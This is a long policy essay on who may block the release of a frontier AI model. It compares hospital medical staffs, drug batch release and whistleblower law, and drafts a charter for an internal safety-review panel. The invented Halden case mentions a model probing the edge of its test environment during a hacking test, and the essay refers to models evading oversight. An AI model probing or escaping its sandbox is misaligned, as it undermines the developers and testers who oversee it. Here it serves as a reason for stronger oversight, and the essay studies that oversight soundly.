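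The public evidence does not show which account is right, and both could be partly true. A researcher who works closely with outsiders may break a real rule, and the company may enforce it more strictly because that researcher has annoyed it. Finding out would require comparing how OpenAI treated the three with how it treated other employees who had handled information in the same way. OpenAI has those records and has not published its evidence.

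A procedure like the hospitals' would have required OpenAI to state in writing which disclosures broke which policies. The researchers could have called METR's staff as witnesses, and neutral reviewers cleared to see confidential material could have read the surviving messages. If the company's account is correct, a hearing would have given its other employees a reason to believe that account.

The three wrote that their dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI circulated a memo in which a research leader endorsed their recommendations, including continued work with outside evaluators, and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." But employees who have not seen the evidence for the dismissals cannot tell what they could be fired for. On October 29, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI to promise not to dismiss staff for sharing safety information, and to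 disclose whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising such concerns.

OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn*, a commentary, relays Aschenbrenner's account. The main official reason for his firing was a document he had shared with outside researchers six months earlier. But he said the company told him it was firing him, instead of warning him, because of a memo about security, which he had written and shared with members of the board. If he was right, OpenAI had punished an employee for giving directors the kind of information they need to oversee the company.

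### What whistleblower law adds

In June 2024, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for better protection in an open letter, as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported. Among other things, they asked companies not to retaliate against staff who went public with their concerns after other channels had failed.

California adopted part of this programme in SB 53, its law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026. The law protects employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic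 risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident.

An employee who sues must show that the report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. Clear and convincing evidence is a higher standard than most civil cases require. A company that cited a breach of its information policy would need strong evidence that it would have dismissed the employee for the breach alone.

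Large developers must also run an anonymous channel for reports, update the person who used it every month, and pass the reports to their officers and directors at least once a quarter. This may be the most useful part of the whistleblower rules for directors who otherwise depend on briefings from management. But a quarterly report could arrive after the company has released the model it concerns.

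SB 53 does not protect disclosures to private evaluators or journalists. After the October dismissals, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, made the same point about California whistleblower law in general. He thought the law probably should not protect them, according to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026). He has a good argument, since a company cannot keep its model designs secure if each employee may choose which outsiders see them. Yet outside evaluators are often the people best able to judge whether a concern is sound. Companies could reduce this conflict by naming approved evaluators in writing and listing what staff may tell them.

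The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which senators from both parties introduced in May 2025, would extend protection to employees and contractors nationwide. As introduced, it would cover reports to Congress, regulators and managers, including reports of serious dangers even if the company had broken no law. Workers who won a claim could get their jobs back with double back pay, and employers could not use contracts to make staff give up these rights.

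Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill gives the employee any power over the decision to release a model. An attorney general who receives a report may investigate, and directors may ask management to wait, but the employee's own legal claim concerns only their job.

### One refusal in two systems

Suppose a California hospital has recruited a heart surgeon who will bring in many patients. A doctor on the credentials committee refuses to sign a favourable report because the surgeon's last hospital has not supplied figures on complications. Suppose also that a reviewer at a California AI company refuses to sign an assessment that a model's safeguards against biological misuse are adequate, because the testers have not finished. A week later, management moves to get rid of both the doctor and the reviewer.

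| | Independent doctor | Employed doctor whose privileges end with the job | AI safety reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can management remove her that week? | No, unless she endangers someone | Yes, if the contract allows it | Yes |
| Does she get a hearing? | Yes, if the hospital proposes a reportable restriction | Probably not | No |
| What can she do next? | Contest the case before a panel, then in court | Sue for retaliation | Sue, if her objection counts as a protected report |
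| Who decides the matter she objected to? | The board | The board | Management, at most companies |

The independent doctor is in the best position. Management would need other doctors to find fault with her care or conduct, and she could normally keep practising until the case ended. If she had also complained to the hospital about the missing figures, the law would presume retaliation because of the timing. But the hearing protects her privileges, not her committee seat, which the staff's leaders may be able to give to someone else. If the medical staff then recommends the new surgeon, the board can appoint him.

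SB 53 protects disclosures, so it may not cover the AI reviewer if she refused to sign without reporting a danger. She would have a stronger case if she had written to her manager that the release posed a specific and substantial danger. California's general labour law also protects employees who refuse to take part in breaking the law. That could help her if signing would have meant making a false statement about catastrophic risk, or ignoring the safety framework that SB 53 requires the company to follow. If she thought only that the evidence was too weak to support the conclusion, neither law clearly applies, even though the company hired her to make that kind of judgement.

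After dismissing an employee who objects, management can ask another employee to sign and release the model the same week. If the dismissed employee wins in court a year later, the judge can order the company to compensate her and perhaps to take her back, but the model will already have been public for a year.

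## Whether the hospital comparison holds

Someone who wants AI companies to copy the organised medical staff could argue as follows:

1. Medical staffs hold binding authority over clinical matters.
2. That authority protects patients.
3. The supports that make it work exist in AI companies, or someone could build them there.
4. Approving a release resembles the decisions doctors make.
5. People with formal power over a release will be able to use it.

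Medical staffs have binding authority over only a few narrow matters, because the hospital's board makes the final decision on who may practise. Nobody has shown that self-government by medical staffs protects patients on average, and the staffs at Redding and All Children's failed to protect their patients.

An advocate can accept both points and still want a veto, since an AI company could give its safety staff more power than a hospital gives its doctors. The other three premises then matter more, because they concern whether that power would work there.

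### What supports a medical staff

Doctors can disagree with a hospital partly because they have sources of independence that the hospital did not give them and cannot take away. AI safety staff have no licence, no enforceable duty to the people a model might harm, and no payment rule that forces their employer to keep them. They have weak versions of two other sources of independence, in that they bring in income the employer needs and share agreed professional standards.

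The state licenses doctors, and an employer cannot revoke a licence. A surgeon who loses a job for refusing an unsafe operation can practise elsewhere, and the hospital has to find another licensed surgeon to do the operation. A surgeon who gives in also risks the licence, because the state can discipline doctors for reckless treatment even if the employer wanted it. At an AI company, management can choose anyone to sign a safety assessment, including a manager who wants the release, and a tester who signs a bad one has no licence to lose.

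A doctor also owes duties directly to the patient, who can sue over poor care, whereas an AI tester owes duties mainly to the employer. The people at risk may never have used the model and usually cannot find out who approved it. California's SB 53 doesn't change this, because it imposes duties on the company, not on individual reviewers.

Private doctors brought patients to the hospital, and the hospital needed the income. An AI company's safety team attracts few customers directly, and its work can delay revenue. Business customers want evidence that a model is safe, but the company can often satisfy them with a report signed by someone other than the safety team.

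The best case for a substitute is that AI companies depend on a small number of researchers whom competitors would hire. Suppose the people who test a model for biological risks jointly refused to approve it, and the engineers who trained it supported them. The company might lose months replacing them. They would not need a legal right to stop the release, just as the emergency doctors in Eugene did not need a vote on their hospital's contract to make themselves hard to replace.

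Researchers hold this power only as a group, and only while most of them agree. It did not protect the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026. It may also be temporary. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) argues that professional credentials certify human judgement that is no longer scarce. Something similar could happen to model testing as AI systems do more of the work. A company that tests its models with other models employs fewer people who might refuse.

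Professional standards also help doctors. A panel of surgeons can compare a colleague's operation with accepted practice, so a board that rejects the panel's finding needs a good explanation. AI companies have agreed on some comparable standards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features that the companies' policies share, including commitments to stop deployment if a dangerous capability appears before the safeguards are ready. But the companies have not agreed on how much danger is too much or which test would establish it.

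*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) compares AI testing with clinical research and civil aviation. It notes that people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about clinical endpoints, the outcomes used to judge a treatment in a trial. Rapid change in AI capabilities makes agreement harder. Without an agreed standard, a reviewer who refuses to approve a release can cite only personal judgement, and management can present an override as an ordinary disagreement between experts.

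A hospital also needs a medical staff to receive Medicare payments. AI companies have no customer as important that requires an independent safety body. Governments could require one in their contracts, but a company that earns most of its money from private customers could give up government business more easily than most hospitals could give up Medicare.

### Proposals to license AI developers

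Licensing could provide several of the missing supports. In a law review article, Sharma (2025) proposes requiring engineers to hold a licence to build commercial AI products. A federal board that included members of the public would decide who counts as an AI engineer, set technical and ethical standards, and discipline engineers who broke them. Engineers would owe a duty to people outside the company and could not use a contract to escape liability to them. An engineer whose employer demanded an unsafe shortcut could refuse by citing the standards, and could take the licence to another job.

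Sharma bases one part of the scheme on the 1981 collapse of a hotel walkway in Kansas City, which killed 114 people. An engineer had verbally approved an unsafe design change, and argued that each engineer was responsible only for their own part. A committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers decided that the engineer whose seal was on the final design was responsible for all of its structural elements. Sharma suggests a similar rule for whoever gives final approval to an AI product, who would then have a strong reason to refuse if the tests were unfinished. But careful people might avoid the job, and the company might fill it with someone less careful, especially if it paid for the signatory's malpractice insurance, as Sharma expects.

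The proposal has two gaps that matter for a release veto. Sharma lets the board decide whether testing a model counts as AI engineering, so the board might license a model's builders but not its testers. Sharma would also exempt engineers from licensing if their research is not for public use, just as doctors who study new treatments in a laboratory are not practising medicine. The prototype that did most of the damage in the Hugging Face attack was for internal use, so the people who built it might not have needed a licence.

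Sharma may also overestimate how well licences protect doctors. In one of the article's examples, a hospital cannot make a doctor see twice as many patients a day if that would lead to malpractice. But a hospital can get much the same result by putting fewer doctors on a shift. An AI company could similarly shorten the time for testing without telling a licensed reviewer what to conclude.

Sharma accepts that state medical boards often lack the staff and money to enforce their standards, and that professions can use licences to keep out competitors. The article's remedies include a well-funded board with equal numbers of practising and non-practising engineers, and enforcement by a separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission. Speed may be the harder problem. Sharma's example of a good standard, psychiatry's diagnostic manual, took thousands of experts six years to produce. If an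 AI standard took that long, few people would still be using the models it covered by the time it was finished.

In the Law Gazette in late 2023, the barrister Jacob Turner and the policy specialist Tristan Goodman suggested a simpler way to decide who needs a licence. They would regulate people by what they do rather than by their job titles, as Britain does in financial services. Their definition covers anyone who "develops AI systems in the course of business", including the paid staff of a non-profit developer. A legislature could define the person who approves a release in the same way, so that a company could not avoid the rule by changing that person's title.

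It is also unclear what a licensed person's signature means if an AI system did most of the work. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* suggests making the signatory strictly liable, or certifying a particular way of working with AI instead of the whole practitioner. The same problem will arise with safety reports if models write much of them.

Other proposals would license organisations. Under *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards and certify the developers that met them. Certification would be voluntary, but a certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over other people's misuse of its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The private body could withdraw that protection if the developer broke the standards.

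This comes closest to the Medicare arrangement, because a company that left would lose its liability protection. That protection would be worth much less if courts seldom held developers liable. Developers might also choose the most lenient certifier, or leave a strict one, as Avera Marshall left the Joint Commission.

The FRONTIER Act would require the largest AI developers to undergo outside verification. House members from both parties proposed the bill on July 23, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office sets the threshold at more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending. Each company that meets it would have to hire a federally licensed verifier, which could see unredacted records at any time. A verifier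 that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, internal use or release. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The verifier would have better information than OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee seems to have, but could not stop any of these activities itself. The company would choose its own verifier, and the bill would require federal auditors to report every year on whether verifiers were still independent of the industry.

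Anthropic has proposed a lighter arrangement. Each company would name an officer responsible for its safety framework and confirm before deployment that it had put the framework into practice. A regulator could check the signed confirmation, but the officer would still work for management. A Senate bill would instead require developers to submit their most powerful models for government testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

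Licences could make up for some of what AI safety staff lack, but none of these proposals gives the people who test a model a protected power to block its release.

### How a release differs from a doctor's decision

A surgeon operates on many patients a year and learns how most of them did. A review committee can compare those results with other surgeons' and notice a pattern. An AI company releases a major model perhaps a few times a year, and each differs from the last. If nothing terrible happens after a release, the company's reviewers cannot tell whether they judged the risk correctly or were lucky.

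Approving an unsafe model also exposes more people to harm than approving an incompetent surgeon. An incompetent surgeon harms patients one at a time, and the hospital can intervene after the first few. A company can release a model to millions of people on the same day. It could start with a small group of customers, much as a hospital observes a new surgeon's first operations, but uncommon kinds of misuse might not appear in that group.

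A company can reverse a release if customers use the model on the company's computers, because it can switch the model off. On June 12, 2026, the US government barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice required the company to withdraw it from the public, according to LawAI. But if a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, other people can copy them and nobody can recall every copy. Withdrawing a model also does not undo an attack it has already helped someone carry out.

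### How drug makers approve a batch

A drug factory's decisions are more like an AI release than a hospital's are, because someone has to approve the finished product before it leaves. American rules give this job to a quality control unit inside the company. eCFR's *§ 211.22 Responsibilities of quality control unit* gives the unit authority to approve or reject ingredients, packaging, labels and finished drugs, including drugs that another company makes under contract. The unit can review production records to make sure any errors have been fully investigated. It also approves or rejects the procedures and specifications that affect a drug's quality, so production managers cannot rewrite a test to let a failed batch pass.

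The unit's members are normally employees, but their power comes from federal law, which treats a drug made in violation of the manufacturing rules as adulterated and prohibits its sale. A chief executive can therefore dismiss the head of the unit, but cannot lawfully abolish the unit and keep selling drugs.

The European Union gives the decision to a named specialist called a Qualified Person. *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001), the EU's main law on human medicines, requires every manufacturer to have at least one. Candidates need a university education and practical experience of testing medicines, and the national medicines authority must register or approve them, according to PharmTech's *The Role of the Qualified Person in European Pharmaceutical Regulations*.

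The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015) explains how the Qualified Person releases a batch of medicine. He or she first makes sure that the factory made and tested the batch according to the manufacturing rules and the marketing authorisation (the regulator's permission to sell the medicine). The annex lists 21 points to secure, such as complete records, audits of the factories involved and sufficient investigation of unexpected test results. The Qualified Person can delegate this work but remains responsible for it. He or she then certifies the batch in a register that government inspectors can see for at least five years.

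Until then, the batch stays at the factory or travels under quarantine to another approved site. The company needs safeguards, such as separate storage, to keep uncertified batches out of the stock for sale. After an unexpected event during production, the Qualified Person may consider certifying the batch only if it still meets its registered specifications and an assessment finds that the effect on safety and quality is negligible. For medicines from outside the EU, the Qualified Person must normally ensure that a laboratory in a member state has retested the batch. The exporter's own results are enough only if the EU has an agreement with the exporting country.

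Qualified Persons work for the manufacturer or under contract to it, so management can replace one who refuses to sign. But the replacement must also have the authority's approval and has the same legal duty. Under Article 52 of the directive, reprinted in *Title IV Manufacture and Importation*, governments must enforce that duty through administrative measures or a professional code, and may suspend a Qualified Person as soon as disciplinary proceedings begin. An AI company that dismisses a reviewer can choose a replacement who needs no such approval and has no such duty.

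The Qualified Person role looks likely to last. A new EU medicines law enters into force on December 23, 2026, according to RAPS's *EU’s new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026). ECA Academy's *EU Reaches Landmark on Reform of Pharmaceutical Legislation* reports that the reform moves the conditions for holding the role to an annex without relaxing them much.

A company may ignore its quality staff even when they have legal authority. In 2002 the drug company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) sent Cheryl Eckard, a quality assurance manager, to its factory in Cidra, Puerto Rico, after federal inspectors had found faults there. Eckard urged the company to stop shipping drugs from the factory until it had fixed the problems. GSK kept shipping them and dismissed her in 2003. She sued as a whistleblower, and in 2010 a GSK subsidiary pleaded guilty to distributing adulterated drugs.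 GSK agreed to pay $750 million in criminal and civil penalties.

Eckard worked for head office, not for the factory's quality control unit, which had the legal power to reject the drugs but did not keep them off the market. The penalty was large enough to worry other manufacturers, but it came seven years after her dismissal, too late to protect the patients who had taken the drugs in the meantime.

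The table compares the three kinds of decision.

| | Operating on a patient | Releasing a batch of medicine | Releasing an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often | Many times a year for each surgeon | With every batch | Perhaps a few times a year for a major model |
| Standard | Accepted practice and the patient's condition | Specifications a regulator has approved | Mostly the company's own framework |
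| Who bears a mistake | One patient | Everyone who takes the batch | Users and people who never used the model |
| How to limit the harm | Treat the complications | Recall the batch | Switch off the model, unless the company has published its weights |

The most important difference between medicines and AI models is the standard a reviewer applies before release. A Qualified Person decides whether a batch of medicine matches what a regulator has approved. The regulator has already decided whether the medicine's benefits justify its side effects. No regulator has made that decision for most AI models, so a reviewer with the same title would have to judge both whether the tests were properly done and how much danger the public should accept.

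The pharmaceutical system did not begin with an agreed standard either. The United States required approval before sale only after a poisonous medicine, sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 people in 1937, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). The thalidomide disaster then led the country to require that drugs be effective. Aviation is a more encouraging example, because industry leaders supported the 1926 US certification law, believing that aircraft would not succeed commercially without federal safety standards.

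### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board had clear legal power to dismiss the company's chief executive. On November 17, 2023, four of its six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and one of the four, later testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for directors that Altman had shown a "consistent pattern of lying" (RTÉ). Altman testified that there had been "misunderstandings" and denied trying to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

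Staff and investors turned against the directors within days. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had promised jobs for all of them, and other investors pressed for Altman's return. Many employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

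The directors had full legal authority to dismiss Altman, but most of them lost their positions for using it. Altman returned five days after his dismissal (Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*). Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had voted to remove him, lost their board seats (CBS News), although The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that McCauley resigned. Sutskever also left the board.

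These events are imperfect evidence about a release veto. Dismissing a popular chief executive is much more drastic than delaying a product. The board also gave employees little explanation. According to OpenAI's summary, a law firm's later investigation found that the dismissal had not arisen from concerns about product safety. Directors who could show employees a failed safety test might keep more of their support. OpenAI's management has since complied with both formal delays that the Safety and Security Committee requested.

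The events are stronger evidence against relying on scarce talent to support a veto, because scarce employees will support it only if they agree with the people who hold it. OpenAI's employees had unusually strong bargaining power, and they used it to restore the chief executive. Hospitals have the same problem. The income that Chae Hyun Moon brought to Redding Medical Center helped protect him from review.

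A government order is harder for staff to defeat, because they cannot avoid it by moving to another company under the same law. The order that forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 had this advantage, but officials can use such power unfairly or for political reasons. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wants Congress to let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, but only with mandatory disclosures and court review.

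### The argument that survives

Hospitals and drug manufacturing together support the argument that a person inside a company can hold back a dangerous product if the law forbids its release without that person's approval, an outside body has set the standard, and the person would lose more by approving wrongly than by refusing. The person also needs access to the original evidence and protection from dismissal. Hospitals do not establish the broader claim that a profession can govern itself inside a company and overrule its owners.

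No AI company meets all these conditions, and the outside standard will probably take longest to create. Without one, a reviewer could still check whether the testers finished every test the company promised, whether the model up for release is the one they tested, and whether its safeguards are switched on. A Qualified Person makes similar checks on each batch of medicine. Management would find it harder to dismiss a refusal on these grounds as a difference of opinion.

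A board committee or a regulator would still decide how much risk to accept. The reviewer would have less power than advocates of the medical model usually want, but that power would be easier to use. A reviewer who refuses a release because the tests are unfinished asks staff and investors only to wait, which is far less than OpenAI's directors asked of them in 2023.

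## How a binding release veto could be written

A company that wanted to give its safety staff a release veto would have to put it in a charter that management could not rewrite during a dispute. The charter might have nine clauses. It would give the veto to a panel of five reviewers and let a committee of independent directors override them only in some cases. No AI company has adopted such a charter, but most of its clauses have a precedent in a hospital or in an AI company's own rules.

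### Which decisions need approval

> 1\. The company may not release a model, give it tools for internal use, or weaken its safeguards without the panel's written approval. The approval must name the uses it covers.

A clause limited to releases would have given the panel no authority over the prototype that did most of the damage in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's document for complying with Californian and European rules covers internal use only "in some cases", and only for the risk that a model evades human oversight. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three House members, would go further by having government evaluators test models before internal or external deployment, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

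The panel could not approve every internal experiment, because researchers may try many versions of a model in a day. The rule could reasonably require approval when a model first gets tools that let it run code or reach the internet. Similarly, hospitals grant a surgeon privileges for named operations and require a new decision for a new kind of operation.

Management may argue that a decision is commercial and therefore outside the clause, as the board of Avera St. Luke's did with its surgeons. So the panel should decide whether the clause applies, and management should be able to appeal to the directors' committee. If nobody can tell whether a model has a dangerous capability, the charter should treat the model as having it, as OpenAI already does with its own risk thresholds.

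> 2\. The company may not proceed without the panel's approval. The panel must decide within 14 days of receiving complete evidence. If it misses the deadline, the directors' committee decides.

A hospital's chief executive cannot grant temporary privileges without a recommendation from the president of the medical staff, and a batch of medicine stays in quarantine until a Qualified Person certifies it. In both cases, failing to respond has the same effect as refusing. A deadline for the panel's vote addresses the objection that the panel could cause deadlock by never voting. If the panel misses the deadline, the model should not be released automatically, because management could then force a release by sending the panel more evidence than it could read in time.

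A company can build part of this clause into its software. OpenAI lists approval by several people among the controls that protect the weights of its unreleased models. A similar lock could keep a model off the company's public servers until three panel members had entered their keys. Engineers could still bypass the lock, but several of them would have to cooperate, and they would leave a record. The clause also needs an exception for urgent repairs, so that the company can fix a security flaw immediately and ask the panel afterwards.

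### Evidence, staff and lawyers

> 3\. The panel may open any record, run any test and question any employee connected with a decision, without asking management. Its approval lapses if the conditions it relied on change.

*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed giving outside evaluators "employee-like access" to AI companies. Reviewers inside the company should have at least as much access.

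The second sentence of the clause turns an existing practice into a rule. OpenAI commits to recording why it concludes that a model's risks are acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning may no longer hold. One such condition might be that somebody finds a reliable way past the model's safeguards. Under the charter, the approval would then lapse, and the company would need a new decision to keep offering the model unchanged. An approval could also lapse after six months, which is how often OpenAI commits to considering whether its reports on its most capable models need updating.

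> 4\. The panel hires its own staff and lawyers, from a budget that the committee sets two years in advance.

California lets medical staffs collect dues and spend them on their own lawyers. The California Hospital Association's *Model Medical Staff Bylaws and Rules* (2019), a template for its members, requires the medical executive committee to authorise the hiring. Dues would not work in an AI company, because a few reviewers could not cover the expensive specialists and large amount of computing time they would need. The panel should therefore have a budget that includes a fixed amount of computing time, so that management cannot delay the panel's own tests by giving the machines to another team.

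Members could delegate the reading of logs to their staff but would have to cast their own votes. The hospital template allows delegation but warns that people can misuse it, and a chief executive would find it easier to pressure a junior deputy than an elected reviewer.

### Choosing and removing the reviewers

> 5\. The safety staff elect three members, and the committee appoints two from outside the company. Members serve one three-year term, disclose their financial interests before selection and receive no pay that depends on a release.

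The practice of electing members comes from the medical staff. The hospital template gives officers two-year terms and bars consecutive terms in the same post, although a staff may choose to allow them. It also bars last-minute nominations at the election, because nobody would have time to check the candidate's conflicts of interest. A single, longer term suits the panel better, because reviewers need time to learn the work and a member who hopes for another term has a reason to please whoever can grant it.

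Shares are a harder problem than bonuses. AI companies often pay staff partly in shares, so a delay that lowers the company's value also costs panel members money. The company could exchange members' unvested shares for cash at a fixed price when they join the panel. Members who own vested shares might have to sell them, which is difficult before the company is listed on a stock exchange.

Critics could object that an elected panel would answer to nobody. It has two outside members partly because the doctors in Astoria and at Redding Medical Center showed how review by insiders can go wrong. The panel should also publish how many releases it approved, refused and delayed each year, with an outside assessment of what happened afterwards. Without the figures for delays, the panel would have an incentive to be too cautious, because the public would blame it for a disaster but would rarely notice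 a safe model it held back for a month.

> 6\. The committee may remove a member only for incapacity, serious misconduct or persistent neglect, and only after a hearing. Refusing to approve a model is never grounds for removal. An elected alternate takes the member's place until the case ends.

The hospital template bars the board from interfering when a medical staff selects or removes its officers. The charter gives the committee more power than the template gives the board, because the panel would have more power than a medical staff. The hearing would follow the procedure hospitals use for doctors' privileges.

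The alternates matter most when management alleges a leak, as OpenAI did before it dismissed three safety researchers. A company must be able to cut off a suspected leaker's access the same day. If the same voters elected the alternate, management would gain little from a false accusation, because the alternate would probably ask for the same tests. The protection should also cover members' ordinary jobs for two years after their term, so that management can't just wait and dismiss them later.

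### Three ways to override a refusal

Under an absolute veto, nobody can override the panel. This is the simplest rule to enforce, because a court only has to determine whether the panel approved the release. But nobody could correct a bad decision. Three of five reviewers could keep a useful medical model from the public indefinitely. The directors would also remain responsible for the company without being able to make its most important decisions.

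Company law makes that last problem smaller than it looks. In Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, the board manages the company except where the law or the company's certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. A veto written into the certificate is therefore much more legally secure than one in a board policy. Both companies are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's public purpose and the interests of people it affects. Even directors of ordinary companies have wide discretion to delay a product for safety reasons.

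Directors can also be sued for doing too little. In 2015 an outbreak of listeria from Blue Bell ice cream killed three people. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder's suit against the company's directors proceed because the complaint plausibly alleged that they had no board-level system for monitoring food safety. Directors who worry about shareholder lawsuits therefore have a reason to want a panel that reports dangers.

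The second option is to let the board override the panel if it publishes its reasons. The directors keep final responsibility but have to defend their decision in public, knowing that their reasons will become evidence if the model later causes harm. This works only if they publish before the release. It also does little to restrain directors who sincerely want a fast launch, because a board with good lawyers can produce plausible reasons for almost any decision.

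The third is California's standard for hospital boards, which may use their final authority only with a reasonable, good-faith belief that the medical staff has failed in a substantive duty. Applied to AI, this standard would protect an honest refusal even if every director thought the panel was too cautious. The California Legislature recognised that either side can act unreasonably or in bad faith, and directors could still intervene if reviewers ignored evidence or used a refusal to bargain over pay. The standard's weakness is that disputes can be slow to resolve, because someone has to decide whether the directors' belief was reasonable. In Tulare, the doctors waited 30 months to get their rights back.

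The best rule depends on what the panel and management disagree about.

> 7\. The committee may override the panel's judgement of a risk by a two-thirds vote, after hearing the panel in private. It must publish its reasons at least ten days before the release. It may not override a finding that required tests are unfinished, that the model differs from the one tested, or that a safeguard does not work.

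Reasonable people can disagree about how much risk the public should accept, and directors have a better claim to decide that than employees do. A finding that a test is unfinished is factual, and management can resolve it by finishing the test. If management thinks the panel has invented such a finding, an outside evaluator named in advance should check it within five days.

The private hearing resembles the federal requirement that a hospital board consult the head of the medical staff directly. Under the hospital template, the chief of staff also sits on the board, with or without a vote.

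### Changing the charter and taking it to court

> 8\. Changes need the consent of the panel and the committee, and 60 days' public notice. No change applies to a decision already before the panel.

The first sentence covers changes that the board proposes, which the two-thirds rule at Avera Marshall did not. The charter should also be in the company's certificate of incorporation, or at least agree with it. According to the preface to the hospital template, the staff's bylaws may not conflict with the hospital's, and judges in Minnesota used that hierarchy against the doctors. Changing a Delaware certificate normally requires a vote of both the board and the shareholders. A company could also issue a special share to an outside trustee and require the trustee's consent to such changes.

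OpenAI's rules for changing its compliance framework are much looser. Several executives can propose a change, the company's lawyers oversee the process, and the company publishes its reasons within 30 days after the update. Notice after the fact would not protect a release veto, because a company could weaken the panel and release a model before it had to publish its reasons.

> 9\. The charter is a binding contract. The panel may go to court in its own name to stop a release before it happens, and a named outside body has the same right.

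California's law on medical staffs lets a court act when someone "is about to" obstruct a staff's rights, before the harm occurs. The law requires the board and the staff to meet and negotiate first, and the hospital template extends that duty to almost any matter that involves them both. This is sensible for a hospital, but in an AI company the meeting would need a short deadline, and the release would have to wait until the meeting was over.

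The template also has a section headed "Non-Contractual Nature of Governing Documents". An AI company's lawyers would probably ask for the same wording, and the panel should refuse it.

### One disputed release

Suppose a company called Halden wants to release a model called Halden 5. The company, the model and every figure in the table are invented.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Management asks for approval to release Halden 5 on day 15. Its summary covers 400 test runs, but the automatic list of tests shows 412. |
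| 3 | The panel's staff open the logs of the 12 missing runs, all from one hacking test. The project team had stopped them and recorded a network fault. In two of them, the model had been probing the edge of its test environment just before the fault. |
| 5 | The panel votes 4 to 1 to refuse approval because the hacking test is unfinished. A rerun would take 12 days. |
| 6 | The chief executive objects that network faults are common and that a rival will launch on day 16. She offers to release the model to 200 trusted customers first. |
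| 8 | The two sides meet. The panel likes the idea of a small release, but only after the rerun. The chief executive appeals to the committee. |
| 10 | The committee hears the panel in private, then hears management. An outside evaluator confirms that the 12 runs never finished. |
| 11 | The committee has no power to override this finding. It orders extra computing time, which cuts the rerun to six days. |
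| 17 | The rerun ends. |

If all 12 runs finish harmlessly, the panel approves the model on day 18 and Halden releases it on day 19, four days late. The rival has had a three-day lead, and the chief executive can fairly say that the panel cost the company sales. If the model escapes its environment in any run, Halden spends three weeks on repairs and the delay looks worthwhile. Nobody could have known on day 5 which outcome to expect. The appeal saved no time, because a rerun that began on day 5 would also have ended on day 17.

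At most AI companies today, the chief executive or another senior manager could have approved the release on day 6, and customers would have had the model on day 15. The missing runs might never have been found, since no one outside the project team had a reason to look for them.

The override rule would matter more if the tests were complete and the panel still thought the model too dangerous. Under an absolute veto, Halden would have to improve its safeguards until the panel was satisfied. Under California's standard, the committee would struggle to show that reviewers who had read everything had failed in their duty. The charter would let two-thirds of the committee override the panel on day 11 and publish its reasons that day. The model could then be released on day 21 at the earliest, which would give an outside body with the right to sue ten days to do so.

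The rival's launch is the chief executive's best argument, and it resembles the one Anthropic gave for dropping its commitment to pause. The committee can consider the launch when it weighs a risk, but the launch is a poor reason to skip a test. When the dispute concerns an unfinished test, the delay is limited, because completing the test usually takes days or weeks. A company that expects such delays can start its tests earlier.

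### Why evidence matters as much as authority

The same panel can be valuable or nearly useless, depending on what it sees. Suppose 5 of 100 proposed releases are dangerous. These numbers are also invented, since nobody knows the real rates.

With full evidence, the reviewers stop 4 of the 5 dangerous models and wrongly delay about 10 of the 95 safe ones, so 4 of their 14 refusals are right. If management sends only summaries and the reviewers' chance of recognising a dangerous model falls from 80 to 30 per cent, they stop 1.5 dangerous models on average and may delay as many safe ones as before. The last column of the table returns to full evidence but assumes that someone overrides half of the refusals at random.

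| | Full evidence, no override | Filtered evidence, no override | Full evidence, half of refusals overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models stopped | 4 of 5 | 1.5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Safe models delayed | 10 of 95 | 10 of 95 | 5 of 95 |
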